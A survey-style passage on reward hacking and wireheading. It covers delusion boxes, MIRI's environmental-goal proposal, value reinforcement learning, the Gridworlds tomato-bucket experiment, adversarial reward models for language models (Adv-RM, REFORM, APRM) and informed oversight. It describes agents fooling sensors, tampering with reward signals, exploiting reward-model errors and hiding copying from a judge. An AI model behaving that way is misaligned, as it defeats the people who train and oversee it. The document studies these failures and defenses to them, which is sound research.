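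These results apply to idealized agents that choose the best plan after considering every possible environment, which no real computer can do. Ring and Orseau also presented most of their reasoning as "arguments" rather than proofs, and Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are incomplete. An ordinary trained agent repeats only the kinds of behavior that training has reinforced, so it might never use a box it had not found by chance.

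*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to expect this difference to shrink as agents improve. It compares an agent to a bear that performs tricks for fish. A simple agent may just associate doing what people ask with reward. An agent with a good model of the world could work out where the reward comes from, and if it got the chance to take control of the source, it would have no reason to keep performing. The argument assumes that a capable agent would pursue reward rather than the tasks that earned it in training.

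### The sandwich example

Taylor and colleagues attributed all reward hacking to a lack of suitable environmental goals, which concern the state of the world (for example, that there is a sandwich in the room) rather than what the sensors report. MIRI claimed more modestly in its announcement that work on environmental goals is one strategy for avoiding reward hacking. This claim is easier to defend because the boat in CoastRunners already had the wrong goal about the state of the game.

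The distinction is useful, though, for rewards that depend on perception. Taylor and colleagues develop it with the example of a designer who wants a system to put food in a room. To train the system, the designer places various objects on a scale in front of a camera, and people label the readings from food as good and the others as bad. Alternatively, a person in the room presses a button whenever food is there, and each press gives the system a reward.

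Suppose the system finds a way to make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this strategy from providing lunch, because the data fit the goal of producing food-like readings as well as the goal of producing food.

Taylor and colleagues think that adding or improving sensors is unlikely to scale to highly capable systems. They do not explain why, but their general standard rules out safeguards that work only because a system has failed to think of some strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that making a sandwich takes 10 units of effort and fooling each sensor takes 4. Fooling two sensors takes 8 units, less than making the sandwich, while fooling three takes 12, which is more. If a more capable system can fool a sensor with 1 unit of effort but still needs 10 to make a sandwich, the designer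 needs eleven sensors. A much harder task would require many more.

Elaborate sensors can still be a good safeguard for a weak system with an easy task. But Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would give a low rating to a plan to fool every sensor at once, even if it could carry out the plan.

### Features that predict the future

The proposal begins with a system that has learned a model of the world. The model represents the world's current state as S, a very long list of numbers. The designer cannot look up which of these numbers represent a sandwich, so a person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system observes. The designer records the state that the system infers, and this becomes the goal state, G.

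The system then assigns every other state a utility according to how closely it resembles G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

Here φ is a function that reduces a state's long description to a few numbers, called features, and the double bars stand for the distance between two sets of features. Utility is 0, its maximum, when a state's features match those of G, and it falls as the distance grows.

The result depends entirely on the choice of φ. Taylor and colleagues test the idea on three states:

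- In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a delusion box, a virtual world that it has programmed.

If φ captured only the current readings, A and B would look the same. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing features from which the system can predict its future observations, whatever it does next. If the system moves the camera, the new angle will reveal a flat piece of paper in state B but will still show a sandwich in state A. Since the two states lead to different predictions, φ has to give them different features, and B plausibly ends up with a lower utility than A.

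This does not work for state C. The system can program the virtual world to show whatever it would have seen in state A, including the view from a moved camera. Features chosen only to predict observations then need not differ between the two states, and C can receive almost the same utility as A. Predicting further ahead would not help, because all later observations also come from the box.

Taylor and colleagues admit that a system is unlikely to build a detailed virtual world to avoid making a sandwich. They consider such behavior more likely when the real task is very difficult.

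### Slow features and the triangle inequality

Future observations cannot distinguish C from A, so Taylor and colleagues consider the state just before C, when the system has not quite entered the virtual world. The system can still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so the observations expected from this earlier state differ from those expected from A, and its features should be quite different too. If C has nearly the same features as A, then φ must change a lot in the single step into the box. Taylor and colleagues propose requiring φ to be "slow", meaning that it may change only a little from one moment to the next.

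In an example with a single feature, the feature's value is 0 in both the goal state and state A, 5 in the state just before C, and 0.1 in C. Entering the box then changes the feature by 4.9. If the largest allowed change is 1, φ has to give C a value of at least 4.

| State | Feature without the limit | Utility | Feature with the limit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a real sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
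| Just before C | 5 | −25 | 5 | −25 |
| C, inside the delusion box | 0.1 | −0.01 | at least 4 | at most −16 |

The same reasoning works with any number of features because of the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If the state before C is at distance 5 from A and at most 1 from C, then C must be at least 4 from A, since the route through C cannot be shorter than 5.

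But the limit applies only to single steps, so a system could enter its delusion box gradually. Five steps of 0.98 lead from 5 to 0.1 without breaking the rule. The system might replace its sensors one at a time, or make the virtual world slightly harder to leave at each step, so that its predictions slowly come to resemble those of state A.

Tightening the limit enough to exclude this path would also hinder legitimate work. If the system starts with a feature value of 5 and fetches a real sandwich, φ also has to move from 5 to 0 in permitted steps. The proposal needs something besides slowness to distinguish gradually getting a real lunch from gradually creating the illusion of one.

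Learning φ is also a problem. The system would presumably learn slow features from sequences of states that occur in training. If it never enters a delusion box during training, no example shows where φ should place C, so the learned φ could be wrong there. Taylor and colleagues called the approach worth exploring but said that it still needed to be formalized and studied in theory and in experiments.

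### Treating the reward as evidence

Earlier researchers had tried to define goals about the world more directly. Hibbard proposed agents whose utility function applies to their internal model of the environment. Such an agent has no reason to falsify its inputs, but its designers have to write the utility function in terms of that model, which is hard if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

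In 2011 Daniel Dewey suggested an agent that starts with several candidate utility functions and treats its observations as evidence about which is right. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. This allows a new kind of manipulation, because the agent can choose a future in which false evidence points to an easy goal.

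In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter show how this happens in chess and propose a remedy. Their agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it considers two theories of what its designer wants. The true theory has probability 2/3 and assigns a loss a utility of −1. The other has probability 1/3 and assigns a loss a utility of +1. Both assign the neutral position a utility of 0.

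Now suppose the agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second theory allows a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would conclude that the designer wanted it to lose, and would value the result at 1. The agent therefore rigs the sensor, because the neutral position is worth only 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does, so treating the reward as evidence has made no difference so far.

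Their remedy lets the agent take an action only if two predictions agree for every state the action could lead to. The first is the reward that the sensor will report, allowing for any tampering, and the second is the reward that should follow according to the agent's current beliefs about the designer's wishes.

Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, since the sensor will certainly report 1, while the agent's beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing honestly passes the test but has an expected utility of

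2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

The agent therefore prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that, among the permitted actions, the agent's valuation depends only on the states it expects to reach and its current beliefs about utility. The agent gains nothing by falsifying the reported reward, because the valuation doesn't depend on it. It can still learn from the rewards it receives.

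The designer does not have to foresee and list every action that counts as tampering, which is a considerable advantage. Everitt and Hutter also tested the method in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor behaviors. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with accurate sensors.

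The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter obtained this agreement in the toy model from two states where they knew the sensor was accurate, but left open how to guarantee it in general. Taylor and colleagues thought the method eased the problem of relating observations to utility, but still left the tasks of representing the state of the world and choosing sensible initial beliefs about utility. The test also depends on the agent's world model. If the model failed to predict what a delusion box does to the reward, the test would not stop the agent from entering one.

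### Delusion boxes in experiments

Amodei and colleagues wanted to study this largely theoretical subject experimentally. Researchers could attach a delusion box to any reinforcement learning environment, but they thought it would be more valuable to build environments in which one arises naturally. In a rich enough physics simulation, for example, an agent might distort its own view by bending the light around it. The aim would be to find learning methods that achieve external goals in many such environments. In a simpler variant for Atari games, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

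*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, includes a small version of the deceived-sensor problem. An agent moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on them. At every step, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent receives a reward for each plant that looks watered. One cell contains a bucket. When the agent enters that cell, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered. A performance score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

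The agent gets more reward in the bucket than it could by watering the tomatoes. An unattended plant has an even chance of drying out within about 23 steps, and the agent can't be everywhere at once, but in the bucket it always receives the maximum reward. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both kinds of agent learned to modify their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

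This result confirms that ordinary training reinforces self-deception when the agent can stumble on it. The agent could reach the bucket in one step from any neighboring cell, so random exploration was enough to find it, and the result is not evidence that an agent would work out a deception by reasoning. Amodei and colleagues had hoped for an illusion that arose naturally from the environment's physics, which this one did not. Leike and colleagues had expected the failure because neither method had anything to prevent it.

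Leike and colleagues also considered the objection that the test is unfair because, as far as the agent can tell, the bucket might be an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. They replied that an agent might tell the difference if it could learn about the reward of one state while in another, an approach called decoupled reinforcement learning. For instance, a person watching from outside could rate a clip of the agent standing in the bucket. With several sources of information, the agent can detect and discard a corrupted one. They cautioned that modified observations could remain a problem even if the agent's learned reward function is well trained.

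### Recent work on goals about the world

Some 2026 work again defines success by an inferred state of the world. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026) considers agents that cannot directly observe whether they have reached a goal, and replaces the usual check with a model inside the agent that judges this from its internal state. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies neural networks that learn to care for a recipient in a small, finite world. It measures care by the recipient's actual state and tests the networks with falsified reports and hidden observations. The recipient's state is available in a world this small, but a language model would have to infer it from text, and it remains open whether large models form a suitable internal description.

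*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that anyone can extract an approximate model of the environment from the behavior of a sufficiently capable agent. This is encouraging for MIRI's approach, which starts from such a model. But the proof covers agents that are good at reaching goals stated in terms of real states. It does not settle whether the same is true of agents that are good only at goals stated in terms of observations, which are the agents the delusion box argument concerns.

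*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines what training produces in agents that steer a simple machine whose hidden internal state they could infer from what they have seen. Because the experimenters know the state at every step, they can measure an agent's reward separately from whether its network represents the state. The two measures can diverge, and a stronger training method only partly reduces the divergence. Training a network to predict observations, much as Taylor and colleagues proposed for φ, recovered the hidden state only to the extent that the observations were informative, and a delusion box would by design make them uninformative.

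An optimizer can find errors even in a good world model. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) considers an attacker who manipulates the model that turns observations into an internal state. Changing that state changes all the values the system computes from it, so the attacker can influence planning, training and evaluation through a single component. In MIRI's proposal, φ and the utility function rely on such a component.

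## A reward function that searches for its own errors

In the failures described so far, an optimizer searched for errors in a static reward function. The first of the ten defenses in *Concrete Problems* is to have the reward function search for those errors too.

### The proposal of June 2016

Amodei and colleagues describe a machine learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function. The system can exploit any mistake in the reward to score higher, whether or not the resulting behavior is what the designer wanted. The system may be a powerful agent, while the reward function is usually "a static object" that cannot respond when the system games it.

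Amodei and colleagues proposed a reward function that is itself an agent and can take actions to explore the environment. This reward agent could, for instance, look for situations that the system rates as high-reward but a person labels as low-reward. They thought such a reward might be much harder to fool, provided that the reward agent is in some sense more powerful than the agent it checks.

The proposal is six sentences long and includes no algorithm. The only experiments the paper suggests for reward hacking concern delusion boxes.

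The passage is also unclear about whether the reward agent searches for new evidence about the world or for wrong scores. In the office, a reward agent with its own camera could lift a rug to see whether the robot had swept dirt under it. This would help with the problem of deceived sensors by supplying evidence that the robot's own camera missed. But the example in the passage is a search for wrong scores, which needs no extra sensor and could run entirely on recorded or simulated behavior. The later tests described below all use this second kind of search.

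Amodei and colleagues also do not explain in this passage how a system would claim that a situation is high in reward. They may have had in mind the estimate of expected reward that reinforcement learning agents often keep. If that estimate is high and the human label is low, the learned reward may be wrong, or the agent may have misjudged where its actions lead. The learned reward would need correcting only in the first case.

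### The proposal as a loop

For a reward learned from human labels, the idea can be written as a procedure:

1. Train the policy against the current learned reward.
2. Search for behavior that the learned reward scores highly, whether or not the policy already does it.
3. Ask a person to label what the search finds.
4. Refit the learned reward to all the labels so far.
5. Return to step 1.

The simplest version has no separate reward agent. The policy itself turns up errors, because training already pushes it towards highly scored behavior. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues worked roughly this way when people kept comparing clips of the agent's latest behavior. A separate reward agent could find errors before the policy reaches them. It could also search specifically for errors, rather than for anything that scores well, as the policy does.

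The table below gives made-up scores for the cleaning robot. One column shows the learned reward after a person labels the robot closing its eyes as worth 0 and the reward model learns nothing more general from that label. The last column shows the learned reward if the model instead learns that any view without the floor is worth little.

| Behavior | True reward | Learned reward at the start | After a narrow correction | After a broad correction |
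|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the office | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hiding the mess under a rug | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Turning to face the wall | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Closing its eyes | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Training first produces a robot that closes its eyes. After the narrow correction, the robot turns to the wall, and after a second label, it hides the mess. Cleaning becomes the best choice only after a third label. The broad correction removes the score for both closing the eyes and facing the wall, so two labels are enough. Cleaning still scores 8 instead of 10, but this does no harm as long as no bad behavior scores higher.

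How much each label corrects matters more as the number of flaws grows. Suppose that 1,000 bad behaviors score higher than cleaning. If each label corrects only the behavior it describes, the loop needs 1,000 labels. If each label also removes a tenth of the remaining flaws, the loop needs about 45, and if it removes half, about ten. Whether the loop is practical therefore depends mostly on how well the reward model generalizes from a correction, which the 2016 passage does not discuss.

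A correction can also generalize too far. The reward model might learn from the label for closed eyes that all dark pictures are bad, and the robot would then lose reward for cleaning under a desk.

### Generative adversarial networks

Amodei and colleagues wrote that their example was reminiscent of generative adversarial networks. In a GAN, the imitator G turns random numbers z into a sample G(z), and the distinguisher D gives the probability that a sample is real. Both train on the same quantity,

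V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real sample and E stands for an average. The distinguisher's training raises V, by giving real samples probabilities near 1 and generated samples probabilities near 0. The imitator's training lowers V, by producing samples that the distinguisher takes for real.

An adversarial reward function resembles a GAN in that each model's mistakes become training material for the other. In a GAN, the correct label for each sample follows from its source, since samples from the dataset are real and samples from the imitator are generated. But when a reward agent finds a strange way of tidying an office, no dataset determines whether it is good. A person has to judge each new case, because the robot's behavior is not bad just because the robot produced it.

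### Imitation learning with an adversarial reward

One way to avoid asking for new judgments is to compare the agent with human demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), published the same month as *Concrete Problems*, applied the GAN method to agents that learn from an expert's recorded behavior without any reward signal. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the steps: the policy acts, the distinguisher trains to tell the policy's actions from the expert's, and the policy then trains to make its actions harder to tell apart. In this version, D is the probability that an action came from the policy, so the policy's reward for an action is −log D.

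Suppose that human cleaners clean up 98 of every 100 messes and hide the other 2, while the robot cleans up 60 and hides 40. The best possible distinguisher calculates the probability that the robot was responsible as 40/(40 + 2), or 0.95, for a hidden mess and 60/(60 + 98), or 0.38, for a cleaned one. The reward is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, about 0.05 for hiding and 0.97 for cleaning, so training moves the robot towards cleaning. Hiding earns less because the robot does it more often than people do, so nobody has to label it as bad.

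The reward here adapts to the policy, much as the 2016 proposal wanted. *RAIL* (2017), which develops the approach further, shows that even inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary training has an adversarial form. The cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed, is the one that maximizes

average cost of the policy − average cost of the expert − entropy of the policy,

and the policy is the one that minimizes the result. (Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are and does not depend on the cost function.) The cost function is therefore the one that makes the policy look as bad as possible next to the expert, which is a search for the policy's faults.

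The method has a drawback as a model for a lasting reward, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, notes that the distinguisher outputs 0.5 in all cases at equilibrium. Once the robot cleans and hides exactly as often as people do, both actions have the same reward of −log 0.5, or 0.69, so a developer could not use the distinguisher to train another robot.

In late 2016 Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine connected GANs to inverse reinforcement learning in a way that keeps the information. Their paper, *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, gives the distinguisher a special form. If q is the probability with which the policy produces some behavior, c is a learned cost, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the probability that the behavior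 came from the expert is

p / (p + q), where p = e^(−c) / Z.

At equilibrium this is still one half everywhere, so p equals q. But the formula contains q separately, so the cost still distinguishes between behaviors. For a robot that cleans 98 times and hides twice, the cost of hiding exceeds that of cleaning by log(98/2), or about 3.9.

Both methods need good demonstrations, and neither can improve on them. A robot that found a better way to clean than any person had shown would lose reward, because the distinguisher would recognize the method as the robot's. In the 2016 proposal, a person could look at the new method and approve it. The robot could then earn reward for outdoing the demonstrations, which is the main attraction of training by reward, but people would again have to provide labels.

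### Where the loop can fail

The most obvious difficulty is the human time that labels require, and *Concrete Problems* devotes its next section to the general shortage of human feedback. Its example of a true objective is how happy users would be if they "spent a few hours looking at the result in detail". At three hours a label, the 1,000 narrow corrections above would take 3,000 hours, while ten broad ones would take 30. The paper suggests letting the agent choose which episodes to ask about, and teaching it signs of success that are easier to obtain, such as whether a person says the room is clean. However, these signs are also imperfect measures, and the search could exploit them too.

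In MIRI's agenda, Taylor and colleagues describe a different way to divide the work. They cite a 2016 result by Beygelzimer and others, in which the learner shows a person its current hypothesis and asks for a counterexample. In some cases this speeds up learning exponentially. But the person has to understand the hypothesis well enough to find a counterexample, and Taylor and colleagues thought that more complex systems might need more transparent hypotheses for this to be efficient. A reward agent would search for the counterexample itself and leave the person only to judge it, which is an advantage when the hypothesis is a neural network that nobody can read.

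The person may still judge wrongly, especially since the search looks for unusual cases. Someone who sees only the robot's camera footage might give a hidden mess a score of 10. The loop never corrects this error, and the refit reward will favor hiding even more. If 20 of the 1,000 flawed behaviors look good to the person, those 20 will remain even if the loop removes all the others, and the policy will move to one of them if it scores higher than cleaning. The loop therefore tends to leave the flaws that people are worst at seeing. Letting the reward agent lift the rug would help, because better evidence would improve the labels.

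Two models trained against each other can also cycle through the same errors. If the reward model learns only from the latest labels, a correction for hiding the mess may erase the earlier correction for closing the eyes, and the robot will close its eyes again. Keeping all the old labels, as in step 4, largely prevents this.

A more basic form of cycling can occur even without forgetting. In the simplest example, one player adjusts a number x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. Neither can gain by moving when both numbers are 0. But if each player takes small steps of size η in the direction that helps it at the moment, the update is

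new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so the players spiral away from the balance point. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5% a step.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) treat such cycling as a serious risk in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. To damp it, they replace the ordinary gradient step with one that uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They also penalize each model for moving far from its starting point and reward it for varying its choices. They prove that an idealized version of their game converges under these conditions, but they do not claim that training real networks finds the equilibrium. In their ablation test, removing the modified step and the reward for variety lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 85.2% to 78.4%.

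Finally, there may always be more errors to find. MIRI's agenda, announced on July 27, 2016, five weeks after *Concrete Problems*, raised this objection to retraining classifiers on adversarial examples, and it also applies to learned rewards. In the example with 1,000 flaws, each refit might remove a tenth of the remaining flaws but create five new ones. The number of flaws would then fall quickly at first and level off at 50, where each refit would replace five flaws with five new ones.

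### Substitutes for the human label

Researchers have recently tested parts of the loop on language models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trace the idea to Amodei and colleagues, who they note never implemented it. They consider human annotators in the suggested role too expensive and difficult. Their own method, Adv-RM, trains a language model as an adversary to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. If A is the score from the reward model under test and B is the score from the second one, the adversary's reward is

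A − λB,

as long as A is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the adversary receives a much lower reward.

The weight λ was typically greater than 1, so that the adversary's reward would favor answers on which the two reward models disagree. Take one answer with A = 4 and B = 1, which both models rate above average, and another with A = 1 and B = −1.5, which one rates above average and the other below. With λ = 1, the adversary's reward is higher for the first answer, by 3 to 2.5. With λ = 10, the rewards are −6 and 16, which favors the second answer, the one far more likely to be bad. When Bukharin and colleagues removed the unequal weights, the strict success rate of their attack fell from 93% to 16%.

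The second reward model does the job that the 2016 proposal gave to a person. To test this substitute, Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between the two reward models with a gold reward, much as Gao and colleagues had done in their study of overoptimization. Greater disagreement went with lower quality on the adversary's answers (a correlation of −0.70), but was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary answers (−0.05). They therefore kept only answers with unusually high disagreement and paired each with an ordinary answer marked as the better one. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data for a new reward model. The method cannot find an error that both reward models share.

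Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, get their labels from the way they produce the text. They train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write the kind of answer people rejected. Their method, REFORM, then builds an answer one token at a time. From the model's likeliest next tokens, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward + α × log(probability of the token),

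where α controls how natural the text should sound. If the reward model scores the finished answer above one that people preferred, the answer becomes a training example of something bad. A matching search uses a normally trained model to find good answers with scores that are too low. Pathmanathan and Huang used these automatic labels because of cost, but suggest that people could relabel the examples.

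APRM, a method from Juneja and colleagues, comes closest to a contest in which both sides keep learning. It trains a process reward model, which judges each step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. A generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematics solution. It scores 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model rejects the wrong step, and −1 if the step is still right. The reward model scores 1 for every correct judgment and −1 for every mistake. A program decides which steps are wrong by comparing their numbers, nouns and order of operations with a reference solution. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model still recognizes old errors.

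In Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the label rests on an assumption about text. The paper covers reward models along with two kinds of model that rank search results. The researchers damage a text, for example by swapping letters, replacing tokens or inserting an unrelated sentence, and assume that the damage cannot improve it. During training they add the penalty

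max(0, score of damaged text − score of original)²,

which is zero unless the damage raised the score.

| Work | What finds the errors | What decides that a case is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 proposal (Amodei and colleagues) | A reward agent | A person |
| Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues) | A language model trained as an adversary | A low score from a second reward model |
| REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) | A token-by-token search guided by the reward model | Its origin in a model trained on reversed preferences |
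| APRM (Juneja and colleagues) | A generator trained against the reward model | A comparison with a reference solution |
| Text scoring (Tamber and colleagues) | Simple edits, some guided by the model's gradients | The assumption that damage never improves a text |

Like the 2016 idea, all four search for errors and retrain on what they find, but they replace the human label with an automatic one. Automatic labels are much cheaper, but they limit the methods to errors that an automatic check can detect. Comparison with a reference solution works for mathematics because reference solutions exist, but it would not help with a question such as whether the office robot should throw away a pile of paper.

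### How well a directed search finds errors

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. To check the results of their search, they asked four annotators to compare each of the adversary's answers with an ordinary one. The annotators did not know which method had produced each answer, and they judged 50 samples for each method. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the answer that the annotators thought was worse.

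The success rate was 100% against a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against a Nemotron model with 70 billion, and 79% against another with 340 billion. The researchers also trained a policy on each reward model in the normal way, but for three times the training time that gave the best results. These over-trained policies produced successful attacks in only 18% to 24% of cases, mostly because their answers were still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. This is fairly strong support for a separate reward agent, because a search aimed at errors found many that ordinary training had not reached.

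The errors differed from one reward model to the next. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. A list of one model's known flaws would therefore have been little help in correcting another.

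In the same experiment, the annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. When language models replaced them as judges, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversary's answers may fool the language models as well as the reward model. A loop that relied on Llama 405B for its labels would have missed most of these errors.

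REFORM's search gave more mixed results. Pathmanathan and Huang compared it with making random changes and with prompting a language model to vary particular attributes of an answer. REFORM was better at finding good answers with scores that were too low, but only about as good as the alternatives at finding bad answers with scores that were too high, which are the errors that reward hacking mainly depends on.

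### Whether the corrections generalize

In the invented example, the number of labels depended on how far each correction spread to similar flaws. Tamber and colleagues measured something close to this by training reward models against some attacks and testing them against others. They took 100 prompts from a public benchmark, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and edited the bad answers until one outscored the good one. The search ran for up to 512 steps, trying 256 edits at each. When the attack was an inserted sentence, they added it to the good answer instead and counted any rise in score as a success.

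The table gives the success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, before and after training that combined several defenses.

| Attack | Before | After | Part of the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | Yes |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | Yes |
| Plausible words suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | No |
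| An unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% | 0.03% | Yes |

The corrections helped considerably against the attacks that the reward model had trained on, but barely lowered the success rate of the one it had not trained on. They did increase the average number of steps that attack needed from 49 to 83, counting a failed search as 512. Tamber and colleagues warn that a reward model can look more robust than it is if the search is too short. They also caution that no method achieved perfect robustness against any attack, and MIRI's point from July 2016 still holds for these models.

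Some defenses also helped against other attacks. Training reward models against inserted sentences also made them harder to attack by editing letters or tokens. But among models that rerank search results, stronger training of this kind was associated with slightly less resistance to such edits, so developers cannot assume that a defense against one attack will help against others.

The other studies found similar limits. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, but Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody tested the result against standard attacks. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs were too alike. REFORM's corrected reward models lost less accuracy, on average, than the uncorrected ones when the researchers made test answers longer, repeated harmful phrases in them or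 misspelled harmful words, but not when they capitalized harmful words. The corrections also slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered answers, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

APRM illustrates how a search determines what a reward model learns. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the question, and eventually it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. The reward model had to catch subtler errors as training went on. Although it had trained only on mathematics, it later detected a missing unit conversion in a chemistry problem. But it accepted a solution that applied a theorem about alternating series to a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues think the generator had trouble producing errors about the conditions of a theorem, so the reward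 model rarely encountered any.

### Policies trained on the corrected rewards

Adv-RM is meant to produce better policies, and it improved them moderately. Policies trained with its reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many training steps as those trained with ordinary ones. In the experiment with a gold reward, the best policy was only slightly better than before, and the main benefit was that its quality did not fall as training continued. The whole procedure took 672 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

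Most of this benefit did not show up in benchmark accuracy. Adv-RM raised the reward model's score on a standard test only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model so strongly against attacks that its predictions on ordinary held-out data became slightly worse, but policies trained on it were still better than those trained on the uncorrected reward model. These results agree with the earlier argument that the errors an optimizer can reach matter more than average accuracy.

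Tamber and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, choose between answers from policies with 8 billion parameters. With one setting of the KL penalty, it preferred the policy trained on the corrected reward 46% of the time and the policy trained on the uncorrected reward 40% of the time, and the rest were ties. The policies trained on corrected rewards also stayed closer to their starting point, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less reward hacking. The difference in preferences is statistically significant but small, and it depends on a judge that may itself miss some flaws in the answers.

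Juneja and colleagues could measure success more directly, since mathematics problems have right answers. They first used their reward model to guide the reasoning of four existing language models, and report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier process reward model. A plain average of their 20 results gives a gain of about 2.3 points. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model directly on the reward, which raised its accuracy on a set of 500 problems from 76.8% to 86.8%. Training on the earlier reward model raised it to 83.0%, and training on a reward based only on final answers raised it to 80.0%.

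None of these experiments ran the complete loop described in 2016. The researchers finished correcting the reward model before they trained the final policy on it, so the reward was again static when the policy could exploit it. If the reward agent had kept running during that training, it would have continued to search the policy's new behavior for errors, and a person would have had to keep labeling them.

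## Whether the checker must outmatch the agent it checks

In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues required the reward agent to be more powerful than the agent it checks "in a somewhat subtle sense", which they did not explain. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, argued in 2016 that greater overall intelligence is not enough.

### Intelligence and information

Christiano considered an agent A that acts for a while and leaves a transcript of its actions. A second agent, H, is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The designer may consult H any number of times to turn the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1, and then trains A to maximize that reward. The difficulty is to score the transcript so that A's best strategy is also to make good decisions. Following Daniel Dewey, Christiano called this the reward engineering problem.

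The simplest arrangement is for H to read the transcript and estimate how good it is. But suppose A has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. A needed to look at only one picture, but H may have to compare the result with every picture in existence to find out that it is a copy. H could be a much better artist than A and still be unable to do this.

Christiano concluded that H has to be better informed than A about what is good. H's intelligence does not guarantee this, because H may not have access to the computation that produced an action, which is evidence about that action. For example, if a cleaning robot has pushed dirt under a rug, it has a record of where the dirt went, while a far more intelligent inspector may see only a clean floor.

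Taylor and colleagues make the same point in discussing informed oversight. Their example is a program that plagiarizes a novel and may be much less intelligent than its human judge. A simple rewriting scheme could hide the copying from a text search, even though a person comparing the two books would notice it. They also give a cryptographic example in which even a more intelligent overseer has no effective way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

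### How much the overseer has to catch

*Informed oversight*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, states the problem more formally. Agent A produces an output y, and the overseer B gives it a score B(y), which A's training maximizes. B cares about a different quantity, U(y). Training works as intended if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that nothing A knows would help predict where B's score is wrong. B can therefore make many mistakes without harm, as long as A cannot aim for them.

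In an invented example, the program's original novels are worth 6 and B scores them correctly. A copied classic is worth 0, but B gives it 9 if B misses the copying and 0 if B detects it. If B detects a fraction q of copies, copying has an expected score of 9(1 − q), which is higher than 6 when q is below one third. If B checks each novel against randomly chosen books from a library of a million, B has to read more than 333,000 books per novel to make copying score lower than original writing, while the program has to read only the one book it copies.

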